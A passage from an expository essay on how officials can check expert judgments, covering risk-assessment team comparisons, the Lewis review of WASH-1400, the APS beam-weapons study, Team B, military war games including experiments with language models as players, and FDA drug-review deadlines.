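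Common inputs do not always make analysts' estimates converge. For the truck's tank, one team's estimate rose more than 600-fold between the two rounds. Where the estimates did converge, that doesn't show they became more accurate, since the coordinators had told everyone to use the same numbers.

The teams also differed over how far the gas would spread. Their estimates of the distance at which ammonia from a burst pressurised tank would kill 1% of people in unfavourable weather ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. For a ship's tank that burst on the water, the teams disagreed about basic physics, estimating that between 8% and 60% of the ammonia would evaporate. For the refrigerated tank, they interpreted "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some took it to mean that the tank vanishes and releases everything at once, while others assumed that the concrete wall around it would hold the liquid.

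How much the teams' disagreement matters depends on the decision. Using a dense population that the coordinators had invented around the plant, the teams estimated how many people would be harmed by an accident with a frequency of once in 100,000 years. Their estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000. The Dutch limit was 10, so every team that did the calculation found the plant unacceptable, and an official applying that limit could have ignored the disagreement. But it would matter to a planner deciding how close to the plant to allow houses, because under the Dutch rule for new plants the boundary would be 820 metres away on one team's figures and 1,676 metres away on another's.

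In an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams, according to Lauridsen and colleagues. This suggests that a single team's stated margin of error is a poor guide to the uncertainty. An official who hires one team learns how sure that team is, but she needs a second to find out how far another competent group would differ. Even the spread between teams may understate the uncertainty, because the analysts in ASSURANCE took many of their failure rates from published collections that anyone in the field might use.

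### The Lewis panel and the Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident. He proposed what became the first probabilistic risk assessment, the kind of analysis that NuScale later submitted. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the commission's adviser Stephen Hanauer was persuaded but troubled, and wondered whether they dared attempt it. The assessment appeared in October 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400.

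Critics disputed the Reactor Safety Study, and in July 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. It chose them for their technical expertise and to represent a wide range of views on nuclear safety. They spent 14 months on the work and heard from the NRC's staff, the industry and outside critics. Lewis said on the record that the commissioners had never tried to influence them. The panel checked the study's methods, data and statistics but did not redo the analysis to produce its own estimate.

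In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the probability of a core melt in Rasmussen's study was too high or too low. They were certain that its margins of error were too narrow, but could not say by how much. The study's data were often inadequate, and some of its statistical methods were wrong. It also dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safety systems together. Knight and Leveson later found the same problem with programmers.

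The panel nevertheless judged the basic method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply it well enough to show with high confidence that the risk of a core melt was far below the limit that experience had already set.

The panel found WASH-1400 "inscrutable" because even specialists had great trouble following any one calculation from beginning to end. It said this had weakened the original peer review, which it called inadequate. It also found that the executive summary, the part that politicians and the public read, described the report's contents badly and understated the uncertainty. Lewis later said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed that the uncertainty had been understated.

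The commissioners accepted the main criticisms. In the *NRC Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report* (January 18, 1979), they withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate.

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open, letting cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency water supply. WASH-1400 had named small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. The accident bore out the Lewis panel's earlier complaint that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect that finding.

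The accident is much weaker evidence about the probability, because a single event fits a wide range of estimates. EPRI, the electric utilities' research institute, thought the study had probably overstated the danger. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the figures could be too optimistic by a factor of four at most. EPRI otherwise agreed with the Lewis panel on nearly every issue, and remarked that the panel had found little that EPRI's own 1975 reviews had not. If so, the NRC could have had most of these criticisms three years earlier. But they would have come from an organisation with a stake in nuclear power, so outsiders had more reason to believe them when a mixed panel reached the same conclusions.

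### The physicists and the beam weapons

In March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to develop a defence that could destroy ballistic missiles in flight. Physicists disagreed about whether lasers and particle beams could do it. That November the council of the American Physical Society, their professional body, authorised a study, and the Pentagon's head of research, Richard DeLauer, encouraged it. The council hoped to publish by the autumn of 1985, but the report came out in April 1987, after 21 months of work.

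Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of AT&T Bell Laboratories led the study group. It also included Petras Avizonis of the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, so not everyone came from outside the weapons programme. A separate committee reviewed the group's work. According to Physics Today (1987), the committee included Michael May of the Livermore weapons laboratory and Charles Townes, one of the inventors of the laser. The study group saw classified research, as the council had wanted.

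The result was Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis (1987), *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, a report of 424 pages. According to The Scientist's *APS: Star Wars 'A Decade or More Away'*, it found that the technology would have to improve by factors of 100 to a million or more. A member of Congress could not check those factors, but she could see that the weapons would still have fallen short even if the group had been wrong by a factor of ten.

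The group did not rule on missile defence as a whole. Asked whether it would work, Patel replied that "we don't know what 'it' is and what 'works' means". The Physical Society's council was less cautious and issued its own statement, which also covered security policy and arms control. The Pentagon office in charge of missile defence objected that the statement went beyond the study and that several members of the group had not been consulted. By publishing the statement alongside the report, the council made it easier to dismiss the technical findings as political.

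Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos National Laboratory soon published a much more optimistic 70-page paper. More than 50 members of Congress asked him to respond on ten points of dispute, and Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel debated each point in *Debate on APS Directed Energy Weapons Study*. Congress now faced Goldman's problem of a novice who must judge between two experts. Canavan described his paper as independent and objective, though his laboratory also designed weapons.

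Later events support the Physical Society's forecast. The decade it had in mind passed without a beam weapon that could stop a missile attack. In 2010 an American laser on board a Boeing 747 destroyed a test missile in flight, but the Pentagon cancelled the programme soon afterwards. This is an imperfect test of the forecast, because the Cold War ended and the government cut the effort back, and the technology might have advanced faster with more money. Still, nothing since 1987 suggests that the group wrongly rejected a weapon that was nearly ready.

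### Team B

A government can also pick a second team because it expects the team to disagree. In the mid-1970s the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, was dissatisfied with the official estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. It proposed that outsiders analyse the same evidence in competition with government analysts. George H. W. Bush, then the director of central intelligence, approved the experiment in May 1976 against the advice of his top analysts, according to Military Wiki's *Team B*. Sixteen outside experts received access to highly classified data and formed three panels, on Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives.

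The panel on objectives, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, became famous as Team B. CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) dates the panel's first meeting to August 18 and lists two generals and Paul Wolfowitz among those present. The report is dated December, so the panel took less than four months. The panel concluded that Soviet aims were more threatening than the official estimates indicated.

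The panel acknowledged in its preface, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), that its members had been chosen from people who already took a darker view of the Soviet threat, but said that they had made every effort to be objective. Perhaps they did, but the selection still reduced what an outsider could learn from their verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a panel would report a grave threat 95% of the time if there was one and 85% of the time if there was not. Its warning would then multiply the odds of a grave threat by only 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1. If the same panel had reported that the threat was smaller than the government believed, the odds against a grave threat would have risen by a factor of 0.15/0.05, or 3. Similarly, the Physical Society's pessimism was stronger evidence because a scientist from an Air Force weapons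 laboratory had helped to write the report.

Recruiting reviewers who disagree with the first team can be useful, because a second team that shares the first team's assumptions will tend to share its errors, and hostile readers look harder for mistakes. Their individual arguments can be right even if their overall verdict was predictable. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* took roughly this view. It supported the idea of outside review and found some of the B Team's criticisms valid, especially on technical intelligence. But it thought the exercise was less useful than it might have been, because the panel on objectives represented only one segment of opinion. The committee examined the procedure and did not try to decide which team had been right about the Soviet Union.

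The subject also made the work hard to check. Paul Warnke, a former arms-control official quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*, accepted that outsiders might usefully evaluate Soviet capabilities, but thought they obviously could not do the same for Soviet objectives. What Soviet leaders wanted could not be measured the way a missile's accuracy can, and the panel chose to describe Soviet ambitions without assessing their chances of success.

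Soviet records have since provided some evidence against Team B's central claim, that a deliberate drive for superiority lay behind the new missiles. The researcher Pavel Podvig, whom the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money quotes at length in *The Soviet Missile Threat* (2008), concluded from these records that the build-up came mainly from the inertia of the Soviet arms industry and the lack of any means of restraining it. He did not regard the programmes as benign and accepted that the Soviet Union may have sought an advantage, or at least parity. The blog calls Team B "an unmitigated disaster", which is harsher than Podvig's own words.

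Pipes defended the exercise a decade later in the magazine *Commentary*. By then its influence no longer depended on officials accepting it. President Carter's administration, which took office in January 1977, paid the report little attention, but the panel's main conclusions had already reached the public repeatedly.

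## Playing a plan against an opponent: war games

Team B's members wrote about what an enemy might want. In a war game, someone plays the enemy and tries to make the plan fail. A defence minister who could not have drawn up a campaign plan can watch an opponent defeat it and then ask her generals how they would respond, though she will find it harder to tell whether the defeat was realistic.

### How a game works

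The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023) defines a war game as a representation of conflict in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences. Unlike a military exercise, a war game does not move real forces.

The organisers first write a scenario that sets out the place, the forces and the opening situation. One side, usually called blue, carries out the plan, and the red side plays the enemy. Each side normally knows only what its own scouts and spies would report. The two sides submit their moves, and umpires decide what happens. Some umpires look up the result in a table of probabilities and roll dice, while others rely on judgment. In the freest games, which *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) calls qualitative, players may describe any action that is possible in real life. Afterwards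 the organisers analyse the moves and report to whoever commissioned the game. A game can take an afternoon around a table, or it can involve hundreds of people and require months of preparation.

A war game is good at exposing enemy replies that the planners had not considered. The red player can find such a reply without understanding the whole plan, and the staff can then study that reply by itself, much as the dam official could have one seam of clay drilled.

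But a game cannot test what its umpires take for granted. In 2001 Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red side in a US game called Unified Vision. According to War on the Rocks, the umpires told him that the United States had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, although the blue commander had never known where they were. The organisers had assumed that future American sensors would find them, and no move by either side could have tested that assumption.

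### Newport between the wars

American naval officers played hundreds of games at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, between 1919 and 1941, according to CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*. Each year's course ended with a month-long "Big Game", usually about a war with Japan. The players were the kind who would later write and carry out the real plans, so they could judge what happened in the games.

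In *Winning a Future War*, Friedman (2018) credits these games with an enormous and perhaps decisive part in turning a battleship fleet into one built around aircraft carriers. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, he adds that the college's comments on the 1933 Big Game led the head of the navy to revise the plan for a Pacific war. The navy followed the revised plan very successfully in 1943–45. This is the clearest case here of a game that improved a plan.

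Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific fleet, is usually cited for the broader claim that war games anticipated the course of the war with Japan. In a 1960 lecture at Newport he said that students had played out the war in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". In another version, which Rocky Mountain Navy (2019) quotes from Friedman's book, he made an exception for the kamikaze attacks. An essay from the Hoover Institution treats the remark as part of a myth and argues that the games mattered mainly because they shaped a generation of officers.

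Even if the remark is true, it is little evidence that the games could predict the war. If hundreds of games included everything that later happened, they also included a great deal that never happened, and nobody in 1935 could have told which was which. The war also brought surprises. Hot Air's *The games the Marine Corps plays* (2023) points out that American torpedoes did not work properly and that Japanese aircraft were better than American ones. A game would not have revealed the bad torpedoes, because its rules had to specify how well torpedoes worked.

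Jon Scott Logel, who teaches in the college's war gaming department, concludes in an essay for the Hoover Institution that the games gave officers "habits of mind" for deciding under uncertainty. This benefits the players more than it does an official who must approve one particular plan.

### The game before Midway

From May 1 to 4, 1942, Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto's commanders played through his plan to capture Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. His chief of staff, Matome Ugaki, ran the game and served as chief umpire. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) recounts what supposedly happened when the American player sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and scored nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the number to three, which saved the *Akagi*. The *Kaga* stayed sunk but reappeared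 in a game about the next campaign. A month later, American aircraft sank both ships, along with the two other carriers in the force.

Later accounts have added to the story. U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) says the umpires cancelled the losses to avoid offending their superiors. Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1* says the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Nimitz later did, and that the umpire ruled it impossible. But Nimitz's carriers waited in ambush, while in the museum's version bombers flew from the island.

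Rob Doane, the museum's curator, doubts the usual reading of the episode. No records of the game survive. The only witness to describe the ruling was Mitsuo Fuchida, a naval airman whose 1951 book on the battle contains known errors and who falsely claimed to have attended the Japanese surrender. Doane also thinks the ruling was sound. In the real battle, heavy bombers from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the Japanese carriers and missed every time, and it was dive bombers from the American carriers that sank them. Ugaki may therefore have corrected a very unlikely roll of the dice.

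The game may even have improved the plan. According to the blog Naval Wargames (2011), the game led to an order that Chuichi Nagumo, the carrier commander, keep half his torpedo bombers armed against ships in case American carriers appeared. On the day of the battle, Nagumo had those aircraft rearmed for a second attack on the island.

Even if Ugaki's ruling was right, his position was a problem because he was chief of staff to the man whose plan was under review. An outsider could not have told whether he was correcting an unrealistic dice result or protecting the plan. Fuchida also recalled that few of the players had had time to study the plan, so although they were experts who might have written one like it themselves, they were poorly prepared to attack it.

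### SIGMA and the bombing of North Vietnam

In 1964 the US government was considering "graduated pressure" on North Vietnam, a strategy of carefully limited force meant to change the North's behaviour. The Pentagon tested the strategy in a war game that April. The archive's summary of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* describes a four-day game with three teams of about 15 players, two moves, and umpires who were free to use their judgment.

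A second game followed later that year. The historian H. R. McMaster, quoted in the blog A Horse of Peas (2009), writes that experts on Southeast Asia played the North Vietnamese government. The American strategy depended on North Vietnam backing down, but when the Americans began limited bombing, these players sent large numbers of troops into South Vietnam's Central Highlands.

The series ran from 1962 to 1967. According to War on the Rocks, it explored whether the United States could bomb the Viet Cong into submission, limit its own losses and keep the war from growing, among other questions. The answer each time was no. The United States still began sustained bombing in 1965 and landed Marines at Da Nang, and the Hoover Institution finds little evidence that the games influenced policy.

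Officials knew the results, and some had played in the series themselves, including the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Earle Wheeler. But a game shows only that certain experts, on one occasion, expected the enemy to respond in a certain way and that the umpires found this plausible. An official who believed that Hanoi would give in could decide that the red team had misjudged it, and the game could not prove him wrong.

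Hindsight also makes SIGMA look more conclusive than it was. According to another Hoover Institution page, the games accurately predicted the dates of the bombing campaign and the Da Nang landing, but the Pentagon was gaming steps it was already considering. A fair test would also count the games whose warnings turned out to be false, which people have much less reason to remember.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

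In summer 2002, US Joint Forces Command tested a concept called rapid decisive operations, a fast campaign that relied on superior information. The event cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive (2024). It involved 13,500 people, but the U.S. Naval Institute notes that most of it took place at command posts. Van Riper again led the red side.

OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail* describes how he struck first, using patrol boats and converted civilian craft to fire cruise missiles at 16 American ships entering the Persian Gulf. The missiles overwhelmed the fleet's Aegis air defences, and the whole force sank in a day. The organisers then refloated the ships and started again.

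Van Riper had expected a restart, since other games had worked that way, but he objected to how the game was run afterward. By his account, officials forbade him to fire on approaching aircraft, banned some of his weapons and ordered him to reveal where some of his units were. According to some reports, he stepped down as commander in protest.

The organisers argued that stopping at the first disaster would have wasted an event that still had much to test. This justifies the restart, because a plan can have one flaw at sea and another on land, and a game that ends on the first day will expose only one of them. But it does not justify the later restrictions. Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* notes that the command admitted in its own review that it had constrained the red side's play so that blue would win, so blue's later victory was no evidence for the concept.

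In a secret memo that August, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002), Van Riper pointed to a problem that existed before the game began. The official plan for analysing the event defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, with no option to reject it. A civilian with no military training could have spotted that, but the memo stayed classified. A researcher requested it in 2013, and the Pentagon took eleven years to release part of it.

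Van Riper's attack was not conclusive either, because the number of missiles that got through depended on assumptions about how well Aegis worked. It showed the navy a danger that it ought to investigate, but not how likely such an attack was to succeed.

### How much one game can tell

Pentagon officials told GAO that games do not predict the future and that nobody should justify a major decision with a single one. Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five competent red commanders would think of a particular devastating attack. One game will then miss it 80% of the time. Ten games with different commanders, who think independently, will all miss it

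0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time.

Few plans are tested in ten games. The Naval War College told GAO that it could meet only about 40% of requests for war games. Pentagon organisations reported spending at least $279 million on war games from 2017 to 2021, not much more than Millennium Challenge alone cost. That total is incomplete because many of them do not track the expense.

Extra games also help less if the same people design them. Officials and contractors told GAO that an organiser can choose a scenario with a foregone conclusion to please a sponsor or avoid embarrassing one. One military command suspected that an aerospace company had used a game to promote equipment it was selling. Several organisations had trouble finding people qualified to play the enemy. Some results were not recorded or were not shared outside the office that had paid for them, so nobody can work out how often games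 miss serious flaws or raise false alarms.

GAO made ten recommendations and by 2026 had counted three as carried out. The Navy, Air Force and Space Force had set standards for training or qualifying their war gamers. The recommendation on sharing data was still open.

Becca Wasser, who then ran a think tank's gaming lab, gave the usual advice, which is to pair a game's results with other research (Gordon 2023, *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*). After Millennium Challenge, for example, the navy could have fired a volley of cheap missiles at a real Aegis system on a test range. That would have tested the assumption that the game itself could not test.

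### Language models as players

Software could replace human players when assembling them ten times is too expensive. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that AI would make games cheaper and easier to replicate. The value of those extra games depends on whether the models play like the people they replace.

The first well-known experiments date from 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which eight copies of a model each ran an invented country through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. Every model tested escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear weapons. The worst was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups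 broadly agreed but differed considerably in individual actions.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six newer models the same briefings and menus of actions that students at US universities had received in four simulations. In the first round, the models matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time, with Gemini and Claude the closest. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. This was no better than chance, since each menu had three to six options and picking at random would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time.

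This comparison has two weaknesses. A second group of students might not have matched the first very often either. Also, the students heard and discussed the results of the first round before they chose again, while the models were prompted to give every country's moves for both rounds in one answer. Each model therefore had no opponent, so the second round did not test its ability to respond to one.

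About a third of the models' explanations rested mainly on stability and de-escalation, and few involved openly adversarial reasoning. Solopova and colleagues warn that this may limit the models' ability to represent the full range of behaviour. This is worrying in a red player, whose job is to think of what a ruthless enemy would do.

Models behave quite differently in other games. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), they played opposing leaders in nuclear crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises his findings that a threat was more likely to provoke escalation than to make the other side yield, and that models under pressure sometimes reduced the violence but never made concessions or withdrew. Real governments sometimes back down, and a plan tested only against these models would never be tested against that response.

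Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts on international relations. They varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% to 23% across the models. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea. An official could therefore get a much more warlike game by changing supplier. The study cannot show which model was the most realistic, because it had no correct answers and no human players.

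### A thousand games with the same player

A single run of a model is as unreliable as a single game between people. Jensen and colleagues got the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis prompts. After a thousand runs, however, an analyst knows fairly precisely how often a particular model chooses each action in response to a particular prompt.

She does not learn from this what other players would do. Suppose again that one player in five would think of the devastating attack, but the players are now AI models, and each model either finds the attack in most of its games or never finds it. If she picks one model and runs it a thousand times, there is still about an 80% chance that she never sees the attack. Using ten different models would reduce that chance to 11%, but only if the models were independent. Ron and colleagues found that models from different companies made the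 same programming mistake, so the true figure is probably between 11% and 80%.

Research outside war gaming suggests that one model's runs vary less than people do. In a supply-chain game in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), the models' orders fluctuated much less than those of human players. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes a task in which a model gave the most common human answers, 33, 50 and 66, but produced the less common ones far too rarely. That may not matter much for predicting an average, but a reviewer looking for an attack that only one commander in five would try needs those less common answers. More capable models may not help, since some studies reviewed in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that they behave more predictably.

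A large number of runs can also miss the effect of a choice that nobody thought to vary. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), models read a fixed history of nine rounds of escalation and then made the final decision. Only the language changed. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. An analyst who ran a thousand games in English would have measured the rate of strike recommendations precisely without learning that it depended on the language.

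Running a game many times with language models is more useful for comparing versions of the game. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested four models that differed greatly in how often they went to war. Adding more powers to the game made war more common for all four, by 5 to 30 percentage points. When the game had a fixed number of rounds, all four went to war every time. A planner could use such comparisons to find which features of a scenario matter most, then use her limited time with human players to test those. She would still need the human players, because four models can share a tendency that people lack. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports 3,604 games between models over the future of Greenland but has no human games to compare them with. It warns that a government relying on a single model for advice would be relying on a single set of geopolitical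 assumptions.

A good move by a model is still valuable. If a model finds a way to sink the fleet in its nine-hundredth game, naval officers can examine that attack just as they could examine Van Riper's. Nine hundred games without a successful attack would be much weaker evidence that the fleet was safe. If the rules assume, as they did in 2001, that American sensors find every buried missile, the umpires will rule all 21 destroyed in every game.

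## Auditing the evidence under a deadline: drug approval

Unlike the umpires in a war game, who have to assume how well a missile works, a company that wants to sell a drug has to measure how well it works by giving it to some patients and not to others. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether the results justify putting the drug on sale. Its reviewers audit the company's evidence, usually against a deadline. They do not repeat the trials, which can take years and involve thousands of patients.

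Researchers also have better figures on the reliability of reviews for drugs than for bombs, colliders or reactors. The FDA approves dozens of new drugs a year and announces safety problems that emerge later, so researchers can count those problems.

### How the evidence reaches the reviewers

Approval comes in stages. The company first submits laboratory and animal results, and the FDA has 30 days to object before anyone takes the drug. Phase 1 trials then test doses on a few dozen people. Phase 2 trials test for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients, and phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. The FDA can halt the trials at any point.

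Before phase 3, the company and the FDA usually discuss the trial plan, which fixes who may enrol, what counts as success and how the company will analyse the results. Without a fixed plan, the company could try many measures and report the best one. Suppose a useless drug has a 1-in-40 chance of appearing to work on any one measure. If the company tries 20 unrelated measures, the chance that at least one looks good is

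1 − (39/40)²⁰ ≈ 40%.

A reviewer can hold the company to its plan without understanding the drug's chemistry. Patients are chosen at random to receive the drug, so if those who receive it do much better than the others, the drug is probably the reason, whatever theory led the company to develop it.

The final application includes data on individual patients. FDA statisticians rerun the main analyses and try others of their own, while doctors, pharmacologists and chemists review the rest. Inspectors visit factories and some of the clinics, where they compare the submitted data with patients' records. On difficult applications, the FDA may consult an advisory committee of outside experts, though it does not have to follow their vote. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) looked at 26 committee meetings on new drugs in 2008.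 At every meeting the experts discussed the label, which carries the warnings and instructions for use, and at all but two they discussed it in depth.

### What the audit can miss

FDA statisticians cannot repeat a company's trial, so they reanalyse its data instead. They can redo almost all of the calculations, and can discover whether the company's analysis handled patients who dropped out in a way that flattered the drug. But if a doctor invented patients, the reanalysis may reproduce the company's wrong answer.

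Inspections are meant to catch invented data, but inspectors see only a sample of clinics. If one of 100 clinics makes up its results and the inspectors pick five at random, they will miss it 95% of the time. They can improve their chances by choosing clinics with many patients or odd results. In 2002, inspectors visited the doctor who had enrolled the most patients in a large trial of the antibiotic Ketek. They found signs of fraud, and she later went to prison.

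But the FDA did not tell its advisory committee of outside experts what the inspectors had found, and the committee recommended Ketek in January 2003, as the former FDA reviewer David Ross recounted in *The FDA and the Case of Ketek* (2007). The agency approved the drug the next year on other evidence, including safety reports from abroad. In 2007, after cases of severe liver damage, it removed two of the drug's three approved uses.

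Reanalysis cannot fix a badly designed trial either. A company might compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival drug, or measure whether tumours shrink even though patients care about how long they live. The FDA can object while the company is planning the trial, but only if someone there notices the flaw.

Even an honest, well-designed trial may be too small or too short. Most of the trials on which approvals depend enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. Suppose that 1,000 people take a drug that kills one person in 3,000. The chance that none of them dies from it is

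(1 − 1/3,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 72%.

If two million people then take the drug, it will kill about 670 of them. A six-month trial of any size would also miss a harm that takes a year to appear.

A second trial is the closest reviewers get to a reproduction of the first, although the same company runs it. If a useless drug has a 1-in-40 chance of succeeding in each trial, it has a 1-in-1,600 chance of succeeding in two independent trials. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that 81% of new drugs approved in 1995–97 had at least two such trials, but only 53% of those approved in 2015–17 did. A single trial can be reasonable for a rare disease with few patients to enrol. Two trials with the same design will share its faults, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers made some of the same mistakes.

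After approval, the FDA collects reports of side effects and can require further studies, add a boxed warning (the strongest kind on a label) or have the drug taken off the market. In its accelerated approval programme, it accepts an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, on condition that the company keeps testing. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 33 had since received full approval, 11 had lost their approval and 8 still had accelerated approval.

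### The review clock

In 1960 a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing the sedative thalidomide, repeatedly told its American distributor that the application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the time the company gave up in 1962, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Kelsey had first objected before she knew of this danger, because she found the evidence of safety insufficient, as the NRC later did with Oklo's reactor.

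Congress abolished automatic approval in 1962. By 1991 reviews took an average of 33 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Patients' groups and drug companies wanted faster decisions. Under a 1992 law, companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to decide 90% of applications on time.

The goal for a standard review was 12 months at first and has been 10 months since 1997. Drugs that promise a significant improvement over existing treatments get priority review, with a goal of six months. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the review period now starts only after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so the company waits about 12 months for a standard review or 8 for a priority review. The average time to approval had fallen to 19 months by 2001, but it was still longer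 than the goal, partly because the FDA can meet its deadline by refusing a drug, and the company may then need months to answer its objections.

Review deadlines affected when the FDA approved drugs. Carpenter and colleagues examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Once priority drugs had a six-month goal, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had dropped about twelvefold. When the goal for standard drugs moved from 12 months to 10, the surge in approvals shifted too. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a missed deadline is obvious at once and threatens the agency's income, whereas the damage from a poor decision may take years to emerge.

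### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. After FDA staff challenged the data in a letter to the journal, the researchers corrected errors in it but stood by their main conclusion.

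Carpenter's 2012 study used a longer sample of 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007. It compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs approved at other times. The 95% ranges in the table follow from the paper's standard errors.

| Later event | Measure | Ratio for drugs approved just before the deadline | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning | Odds | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
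| Withdrawal for safety reasons | Odds | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts (drugs approved since 1996) | Number | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Company stops selling a form of the drug | Odds | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The largest ratio is the least certain, because few drugs are withdrawn. The last range includes 1, so that result could be due to chance.

Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Brennan's *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (2017) reports that 32% of them had at least one later safety event. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings, 59 FDA safety communications and 3 withdrawals. Events were more common among drugs approved near the deadline, psychiatric drugs, biologics (medicines made from living cells) and drugs with accelerated approval.

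The FDA's rate of missed flaws therefore depends on what counts as a flaw. It is 32% if every safety event counts, but 1.4% if only withdrawals for safety reasons count. Neither figure includes drugs that turned out not to work or harms that nobody has noticed.

### Whether haste caused the harm

Reviewers tend to use all the time available for hard decisions. They can approve a clearly safe drug early, but if a trial produces a worrying result, they will ask more questions and may finish close to the deadline. The worrying drug would probably cause more problems later than the safe one, even if the reviewers had taken another year.

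Downing's data fit this explanation. Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer safety events, according to Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, studied safety actions before and after a 2007 law expanded the FDA's powers. It found that drugs with reviews longer than 400 days needed a first safety action sooner than others, according to AJMC. Both results are the opposite of what we would expect if short reviews were the main cause of later problems.

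Safety events also varied with the type of drug, affecting 60% of the psychiatric drugs in Downing's sample but only 21.4% of those for cancer and blood diseases, according to Fricker. Carpenter and colleagues allowed for the disease, the drug's novelty and its priority status, and matched similar drugs in a further analysis. But they could not measure how worrying an application had looked to its reviewers.

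A later safety event does not always mean a reviewer made a mistake, either. When the FDA looks harder for problems, it finds more of them. Doernberg and colleagues found that drugs with a legally required follow-up study had their first safety action in about a third of the usual time. Among the 52 cancer drugs, 79% of those that earned full approval had a later safety action, compared with 55% of those that lost their approval. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that safety actions are more common among drugs the FDA should have refused.

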